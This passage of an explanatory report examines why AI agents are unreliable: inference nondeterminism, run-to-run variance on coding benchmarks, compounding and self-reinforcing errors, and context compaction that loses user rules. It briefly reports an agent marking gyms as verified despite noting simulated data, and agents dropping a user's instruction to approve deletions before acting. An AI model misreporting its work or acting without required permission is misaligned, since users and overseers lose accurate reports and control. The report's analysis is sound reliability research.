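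Horace He identified batch size as the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had given a version of this explanation. He showed that a graphics chip repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times with identical results, and pointed out that the computation from text to scores normally uses no operation that depends on which processor finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same replies, but a single user can't arrange that because other users' requests keep changing. The airline's agent may therefore act differently depending on what other requests the server is handling, even though no information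 passes between customers.

### How a rounding error changes a word

Most rounding errors have no effect because the most likely token leads by a wide margin, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware and batch configuration. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word at temperature zero.

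A gap of almost six percentage points is still a near-tie, because it corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.125. That is the smallest difference bfloat16 can represent for scores between 16 and 32.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often this happens in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Going from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating a request in the same batch never changed anything.

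A 0.19% rate of change per token adds up over an agent's run. If each token changed independently at this rate, about 60% of 500-token replies would contain at least one change, as would virtually every 5,000-token run. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so later tokens can differ without another rounding error.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large language model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless, as many are.

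How much scores vary at temperature zero depends on the task. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for agents, ran GPT-4o-mini six times on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. *EnvPilot* (2026) tested an agent that sets up software projects. In three runs on 112 tasks, the agent completed 78, 84 and 87. The smaller number of tasks explains part of the wider spread. The agent also worked through many steps and relied on outside services, whose responses can vary.

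Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size changed the score gaps at about 54% of steps when the text was 384 tokens long and the batch held eight or 16 requests. At 512 tokens it changed none, because the kernels happened to add numbers in the same order. A company that tested its agent only at that length would wrongly conclude that its server was repeatable.

### What exact repeatability costs

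Engineers can remove the batch effect, but doing so usually slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab did this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch size. In the company's test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a program for serving models, had a deterministic mode built on this work.

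Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that the slowdown from exact repeatability is especially large when only a few requests need it. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable reply, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42 (January 2026), generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, where the order of addition is always the same. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system discards the original and everything after it, and continues from the corrected token. In the same test it produced 911 tokens per second. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking further by recomputing only the steps where the top two scores are close.

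Zhao and colleagues, whose system CoRun appeared in August 2026, keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size instead. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch with dummy entries to a constant size, 256 in their tests. On three large models, it produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. The dummy entries are wasted work, so CoRun suits a busy server and performs badly on a quiet one. Zhao and colleagues also found that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request had to be repeatable. On one model, LLM-42 discarded 45% of the tokens it generated.

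Even the "deterministic" modes of current software do not remove all of the variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. On the small model Gemma3-4B, every configuration they tried gave different scores for the same text in some circumstances, for example when the server had split a long prompt into different pieces. Many of these differences would be too small to change a token. Their own system, released in September 2026, comes with a machine-checked proof that such choices cannot affect the scores, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. It is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs and runs on only one graphics chip. The proof assumes that some components, including the compiler, work correctly.

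Two other remedies leave the batches unchanged. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic, which removed nearly all the variation in their tests. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32 bits, but report that it requires roughly twice the memory and computation. They also trained small models to widen the gap between their top two scores. This reduced the share of replies that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered the models' accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

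An airline that rents its model from a supplier can use these methods only if the supplier offers them. The methods also make only the model repeatable. If a flight search returns the same flights in a different order, the model receives different text, so even a perfectly repeatable model may act differently.

### 60,000 coding runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, is the most thorough measurement of how this randomness affects agents. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the result.

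The study covered three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. None was among the strongest models of its time. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and again at zero. Ten runs of 500 tasks for each of the 12 combinations gave 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

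The table gives the average share of tasks solved in a run, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model (recommended temperature) | Harness | At recommended temperature | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
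| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from one run per task, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that such a gain may be luck. They calculate that a researcher would need about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a true difference of two points, and about 36 to detect a difference of one point.

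Temperature zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six combinations, and the spread was slightly larger for four of them. An agent takes so many steps that its runs are likely to diverge somewhere even at temperature zero. The spread then depends on how many tasks the agent could solve by one route and fail by another.

The total score hides most of this variation. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, and all ten of its total scores were within a few points of that. But over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and only 15.5% every time (pass^5). It therefore solved about 37% of the tasks in some attempts but not others. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, that share was 27%.

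The choice of harness made a much bigger difference than chance did. Devstral-2 solved nearly twice as many tasks in nano-agent as in R2E-Gym.

Runs diverged very early, typically within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

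In one task, an agent running Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only one file, whose location it had assumed, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

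Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that grew into opposite outcomes. That may be right, but two runs can't establish it, because each run also had many later steps where chance could have changed the result. A better test would restart the agent many times from each version of the 94th token and compare the success rates. The study also covers only coding and harnesses that never shorten the text, so it doesn't measure any variation that compaction adds.

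### When randomness helps

The table also shows that DeepSWE-preview solved fewer tasks without randomness. In nano-agent, it solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. In R2E-Gym, its score fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration makes this model better at solving problems.

The benefit is not general, since Devstral-2 did equally well at both settings, as did Qwen3-32B in nano-agent. DeepSWE-preview may work best at the temperature its makers recommend. Another possible reason, mentioned by Joshi and colleagues, is that always choosing the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command would waste its run.

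Retries take more direct advantage of variation. Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 63.5% on one attempt and 76.2% when any of five attempts could count. The largest gain in the study, 24.9 points, came from the same model in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where retries should in theory have been identical. For questions with a single correct answer, a related method called self-consistency samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer.

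Retries help only if there is a way to identify the good attempt and the bad ones do no harm. Coding tasks checked by software tests meet both conditions fairly well, but booking changes do not, because every attempt affects a customer.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that exact repeatability is the wrong default for language models. A single run at temperature zero shows only one of many possible outputs, so it can miss a dangerous reply that the model would give once in a thousand attempts. They would rather operators keep the distribution of outputs stable and make sure that the meaning and safety limits hold whichever output is sampled. The argument is strong for testing, since a failure rate can't be measured from one run, but weaker for an agent in service. If the fixed output is safe and sampling occasionally produces a dangerous reply, the customer is better off with the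 fixed output.

Gond and colleagues want ordinary sampling for creative work but exact repeatability for tests, audits and debugging, where an engineer has to reproduce a fault before fixing it.

### Repeating an error exactly

An agent can behave exactly the same way every time and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that returned zero for every score would satisfy their definition of determinism. If the most likely token at some step begins a wrong action, an agent at temperature zero on a deterministic server will take that action every time.

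Consistent mistakes also occur without any such server. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 200 questions and counted the different sequences of actions each one used. On the hard questions, a model used at most two sequences in 61 cases, and in 52 of these its answers were marked wrong. The paper attributes about 70% of the 52 to real errors. The share marked wrong is high partly because a question counted as hard only if the models got it wrong most of the time. Still, an operator who took consistent behaviour on these questions as a sign of a correct answer would usually have been mistaken.

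A deterministic agent can still behave differently when its input changes, because determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same text. A one-word difference changes the scores, usually by far more than rounding does, and can lead the agent to choose a different action.

An airline's deterministic booking agent would still charge wrong fees on one request in five if it skipped the fare rules whenever a customer wrote "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning", and a fifth of customers wrote it that way. Five test runs of "Friday morning" would all succeed, but they would provide no more evidence than one run, because a deterministic agent gives the same result each time. The airline would have to test different requests to find the fault.

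## How one mistake spreads through a long task

Random draws and rounding errors can lead two runs of the same agent to take different actions. A single different action can then ruin the rest of a run, because later steps depend on what earlier steps left behind. The booking agent needs perhaps eight steps to move a flight, while a coding agent may need a hundred.

### What small error rates add up to

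In the simplest model, a task has *N* steps. Each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake makes the task fail. The task then succeeds with probability p^N. If *p* is 0.99, an eight-step task succeeds 92% of the time, but a 69-step task succeeds slightly less than half the time.

The same formula gives the number of steps, *H*, that an agent can complete at a required success rate *s*. Setting p^H = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* ln *p* = ln *s*, so:

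H = ln *s* / ln *p*

For *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising *p* to 0.999 gives about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

People have drawn opposite lessons from this arithmetic. The pessimistic one is that small error rates add up, so an agent that seems almost perfect on single steps will usually fail at long tasks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun reasoned from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

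Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, stress the optimistic lesson that small gains in accuracy per step can make the achievable task much longer. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. They apply this to data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found that the length of software task leading models can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months. In the formula, each doubling requires the agent to halve its error rate, for example from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, so the gain needed per step keeps shrinking. The comparison is loose, because METR measures length by the time a task takes a person, not by the number of steps.

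The table also shows that the number of steps an agent can manage depends heavily on the required success rate. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step can manage 693 steps if failing half the time is acceptable, but only ten if it has to succeed 99% of the time. An airline that lets its agent deal with customers unsupervised needs the higher success rate, shown in the right-hand column.

### Where the formula breaks down

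Real agents can recover from mistakes, which the formula rules out. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects an error, about 11% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step, about 60% do. Halving the rate of new errors without any correction would raise the 11% only to about 31%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an agent that makes more mistakes can be more reliable if it corrects them.

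The formula also assumes that steps are independent. If they are not, the chance of a run with no mistakes is still a product, but each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this probability differs from a step's average accuracy and is hard to measure late in a run, because few runs get that far without a mistake.

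When mistakes are not independent, success can be more or less likely than p^N. Suppose an agent does 100 runs of 69 steps and gets 1% of all steps wrong, which is 69 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, about half the runs contain at least one. If they all fall in seven runs, the other 93 are flawless. An agent whose mistakes cluster therefore succeeds more often than the formula predicts from its average accuracy, although its failed runs contain more mistakes.

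*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with the results of ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper suggests that an agent tends to persist in an error once it has made one. This is a doubtful explanation for the shortfall, since persistence mostly affects runs that have already gone wrong, and the formula already counts those as failures.

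Length itself seems to have made mistakes more likely. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones, and earlier subtasks could not have caused those failures. Not every model did worse than predicted. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas applying the formula to the short-task average would give about 34%. The average did not fall further on very long tasks, where it was 52.1%.

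### Mistakes that stay in view

Because the model rereads the whole text at each step, it also rereads its own mistakes, and this may make further mistakes more likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the p^N model's assumption that it stays constant. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying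 forward a wrong total does not by itself explain the fall.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the text getting longer or from the model's own mistakes building up in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, although the length of the text stayed about the same. The researchers call this effect "self-conditioning". Larger models handled long, error-free texts much better, but remained sensitive to errors.

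Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Reasoning models did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were correct, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the text also helped non-reasoning models.

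Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, or about 99.99% accuracy per addition by the length formula. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Both models are now old, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work people give agents.

Later research casts doubt on whether reasoning solves the problem in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems and had them try again. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new errors tended to be similar in structure to the old ones. Telling the models that the earlier attempt was wrong did not eliminate the effect.

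*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that reasoning and ordinary models were less accurate when more of their previous work was wrong. Past mistakes affected accuracy less in code. This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment with planted errors, because a hard problem causes mistakes both early and late in an answer.

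*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. A second identical failure raised the likelihood of another repeat by a further factor of about 28. Error messages that quoted the failed call, as many do, also roughly doubled the likelihood of a repeat.

These results probably differ from those for Qwen3 because the tasks differ. A model adding numbers needs only the last total, but an agent repairing a program cannot ignore its earlier changes, because they are still in the files. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how susceptible those are.

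### 2,518 labelled runs

Experiments that plant errors show that one error can cause more. To find out how often mistakes follow one another in ordinary runs, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 trajectories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and released a benchmark based on them, TRAVERSE. Of the trajectories, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench (which they class as computer use), 565 from software repair tasks and 102 from biological data analysis. The agents ran on models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families.

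The researchers called a step an error if it met three conditions. It had to be a decision that changed something, not just a look at the environment. It had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. And it had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Annotators must have applied the last condition loosely, since some runs succeeded despite an error.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed substantially on where the mistake occurred, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For software and computer use, the researchers also checked and standardised the labels that earlier datasets gave to every step, so they could measure how often one error followed another.

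| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Only 30.5% of runs with a first mistake went on to solve the task. Rahman and colleagues report that software agents solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, even though their reasoning usually overlooked it, while computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to failing tests and error messages, which signal to a software agent that something is wrong and later confirm the repair. They describe the recovery results as directional because some samples are small.

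Mistakes would cluster on hard tasks even if none caused the next, so the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% does not show that one mistake makes the next 13 times as likely. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong on 19 tasks out of 20 and 50% wrong on the other, with every step independent. Across all the tasks, the next step is wrong 2.3% of the time after a correct step and 36.5% of the time after a wrong one. These rates are close to those in the software runs, even though no mistake in this example causes another.

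The example is extreme, and real mistakes surely spread to some extent. But a fair estimate would have to compare steps within the same task or, better, within the same run. Annotators may also count one bad decision several times. If an agent spends ten steps carrying out a plan that can't work, they may mark all ten as wrong.

Rahman and colleagues tried to distinguish new mistakes from consequences of earlier ones. They used language models as judges, so the resulting figures are less certain than the human labels. The share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the most common type, but only 35% of them were new. A typical sequence might begin with a false assumption about which version of a program is installed and end with a string of rejected commands. Someone who counted only the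 rejected commands would miss the assumption that caused them.

Annotators had labelled the final step correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. Most runs would end on a correct step in any case, because the rates in the table imply that roughly 95% of software steps and 89% of computer-use steps were correct overall. An operator therefore can't reliably tell from an agent's last step whether the task succeeded.

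### How early the trouble starts

If mistakes spread, the timing of the first one matters. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,794 coding runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each of the 1,184 failures, they labelled the first visible sign of trouble and the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run and decided the final labels.

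Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7. Half were beyond recovery by around step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of trouble by around step 16, so an operator who waited for one would often be too late. The researchers acknowledge that "beyond recovery" means only that the agent did not recover. A person who stepped in at step 13 might still have saved the run.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs where they could calculate the timing, the fault that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the 95 runs, the run's record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents usually ignored it. In one run, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

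An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent's new plan changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same problem returned in a different form.

These figures need caution because Claude annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how well it agrees with people using the same protocol. They compared its choices with the decisive steps that people had previously marked in 88 of the runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Claude chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Earlier choices were expected because Claude was instructed to choose the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure.

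Many of the runs were also short. The 59 runs from one system had a median of nine steps, and 18% of the way through a nine-step run is only the second step. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain the same early faults.

The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows how one mistake can take up a whole run. This run is from a different collection than the 95. The agent took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside itself: renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague. Once it believed that Alex had the question, waiting for a reply was reasonable. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake. Under the p^N formula, the 81 turns of waiting would count as 81 more chances to go wrong, but the run would have failed without any further mistake.

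### One early error or gradual drift

*Capable but Unreliable* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about timing. It compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, it lists the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. It then scores how closely each run's tools match this list, from 0 to 1.

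The paper concludes that agents drift gradually from the usual path and that no single early mistake causes the failure. If one early error decided the outcome, failed runs should match that path less well than successful runs from the start. The paper found no statistically significant difference at 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through. A small gap of 0.015 appeared at 75%, and it reached 0.039 by the end.

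It also found that drift makes further drift more likely. After an agent called a tool outside the usual set, the chance that its next call was also outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The calculation compares calls within the same run, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the increase. This is better evidence of spread than the larger jump in TRAVERSE, although an unusual tool call is not necessarily a mistake, and a difficult stretch within a run could also lead to several unusual calls in a row.

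The case against early errors is weaker because the measure covers only the names of the tools the agent uses, not how it uses them. If the booking agent misreads Friday's date at the start, it will still look up flights and fare rules, as it does on a good run. It will use different tools only later, when the customer objects and it has to search for another solution. An early misreading could therefore look like gradual drift.

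The estimated gap was 0.011 a quarter of the way through, 0.012 halfway and 0.015 at three quarters. Only the last was statistically significant, but the three are similar in size. The data are therefore also compatible with a small early difference that the test was not sensitive enough to confirm.

The studies also cover different failures. *Capable but Unreliable* excludes model-task pairs in which the model failed every time, which made up 65% of the total. The studies that found early errors include such cases. An agent that misunderstands a task in the same way on every run makes an early, decisive error but fails consistently, so some of the early errors in those studies may have nothing to do with instability. Intermittent failures could still begin later and develop more gradually.

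Some failed runs probably result from one decisive error and others from gradual drift. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, in which trouble built up over several weak decisions. Comparing how often agents succeed when restarted from just before and just after suspected mistakes could show how common each pattern is. A large drop in the success rate at one step would indicate a decisive error, while a series of small drops would indicate drift.

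### Slow decline or sudden collapse

The p^N formula predicts a smooth decline that is steepest at the beginning. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different shape in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, using HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled stages by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

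In each area, success held fairly steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Web tasks only had to get slightly longer before the drop, while operating system and database tasks reached it later. The researchers conclude that no single length marks where agents break down in every area. They attribute much of the failure on longer tasks to poor planning and to agents losing track of earlier information. Both models tested are well behind current ones, so the breaking points have probably moved, and newer models may decline differently.

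An agent can collapse suddenly within a single run, which is different from average success dropping sharply as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, discusses such collapses in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit on most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into what the survey calls a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The collapses did not coincide with the context window filling up.

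Independent small mistakes would be unlikely to produce this result, because each would cost the business a little money and profits would cluster around an average. A split between profitable runs and disastrous ones suggests that some mistakes lead to many more. Averages can hide sudden collapses, because the share of runs still working falls smoothly if they collapse at different times.

Chen and colleagues describe independent errors as "a useful null model", a baseline for comparison with real results. They find no general theory that predicts how reliability falls with task length. So an airline that wants its agent to rebook a party of 30 in one run cannot calculate the success rate from single bookings, and would have to test the agent on group bookings.

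## What the context window cannot hold

Rebooking a party of 30 also produces far more text than rebooking one passenger. If rebooking each passenger takes eight steps of about 2,000 tokens each, one passenger uses about 16,000 tokens and the whole party about 480,000, more than some context windows hold.

An agent can lose information from its working text in three ways. The text may outgrow the context window, so the harness cuts part of it. The text may fit, but the model may fail to use the information. Or the harness may replace the text with a summary that leaves out something important.

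In their survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of steps a task needs, the number of tokens a model can read at once, and whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. A harness can complete a long task with a small context window by summarising as it goes, while a model with a huge window may start each session without any information from the last one.

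### A token budget for an inbox

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, the standing instructions, tool descriptions, every message, every tool result and everything the model writes, including its reasoning, take up space in the window. Recent Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier steps in the window by default, whereas many older ones dropped it. Keeping it fills the window faster but preserves the reasons for earlier decisions.

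For *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test inbox of 460 emails for an agent to sort. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, an average of 341 each, and the agent could list them in pages of up to 25. The budget below assumes full pages, 3,000 tokens for instructions and tool descriptions, and 500 tokens per page for the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

| | After 11 pages (275 emails) | After the whole inbox |
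|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Emails | 93,900 | 157,000 |
| Reasoning and tool calls | 5,500 | 9,500 |
| Total tokens | 102,400 | 169,500 |

Tool results take up more than 90% of the space in the context window. The user's instruction not to act without permission takes up about ten tokens, or one in 10,000 of the total.

The harness in this experiment compacted the text at 100,000 tokens, which the agent in the budget would reach on page 11, with 185 emails still to read. The largest current windows hold about ten times as much. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have windows of 1 million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which the input can use at most 922,000. The whole test inbox would use 17% of a million-token window. About 2,750 such emails would fill it, and many real inboxes hold more.

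An agent may also have less room than its model allows. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Sonnet 5 compacts the conversation at 500,000 tokens although its window is twice as large, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

### When the harness cuts the text

If the input is longer than the window, Anthropic's service rejects the request with an error. If the input fits but the reply reaches the limit, the service cuts the reply short. Both failures are easy to notice, and harnesses avoid them by removing text beforehand.

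The simplest method is to drop the oldest messages first, as some chat programs do, but the oldest message usually contains the user's request and any accompanying rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a harness that kept only the five most recent turns of histories about 100,000 tokens long. Rules in the user's first message almost never survived. In real coding runs, 17.5% of rules survived because the agent had sometimes repeated them while it worked.

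A more selective method is to clear old tool results and leave everything else. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested a version that keeps roughly the last 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The agent can still see that it looked up the fare rules, but it has to look them up again to read them. The researchers combined this method with summaries, and on one benchmark the combination scored about the same as summaries alone.

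### Text that fits but goes unused

A fact can be in the window without affecting what the model does. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models of the time used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long text. Anthropic's guide warns that accuracy and recall still get worse as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot", but it gives no figures.

Agents can overlook information even in fairly short texts. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced contained evidence against the agent's mistake. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence, though in some cases no agent had seen it. The researchers excluded records longer than 200,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 tokens of English, so a full million-token window cannot explain these failures.

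Clutter in the context window does seem to hurt performance. Salle and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that clearing old tool results improved performance on a search test by 29%, though both the figure and the test are the company's own. The agent presumably did better with less information because the remaining text was easier to use.

Their main experiment tested this indirectly by varying the point at which the harness compacts the text, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper's results or rebuilding a program from its documentation. Late compaction should have lowered the scores if long texts seriously harmed the models, and early compaction should have lowered them if summaries lost information the agent needed. But the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed.

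So either both effects are small on these tasks or they cancel out. The test provides no evidence about texts of 600,000 or 900,000 tokens. It also used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting. The scores cover only runs that produced a valid submission, so they leave out any run in which the agent got completely lost. On research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did much worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 or later.

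### How compaction removes an instruction

Salle and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents that compacts text in the usual way. After each reply, it compares the number of tokens used with a threshold, which most harnesses set at 90% to 95% of the window. At the threshold, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far. It then replaces the conversation with a new one containing the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

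The user's messages are now gone, and a rule the user gave in one of them survives only if the summary repeats it. As *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains, each summary is the agent's only record of the earlier steps and the input for the next summary, so a rule that drops out once is unlikely to come back. Some harnesses, including the one in that paper, never compress the original task instruction, but rules the user adds later can still be lost.

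A summary is also much shorter than the text it replaces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that summaries of histories of about 100,000 tokens averaged between 349 and 857 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of conversation. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were almost as long, so a summary of a longer history has room for a smaller share of the details.

Suppose the inbox agent's summary reads, "Reviewed 275 emails. Found 90 promotions to delete. Next: go through the remaining 185." The summary is accurate and records enough for an agent to continue the task, including where it stopped and which emails to look for. But it omits that the user wanted to approve the deletions first. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the user's rule. Their prompt for the summary explicitly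 asked for constraints that should persist, but the models often left them out.

### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

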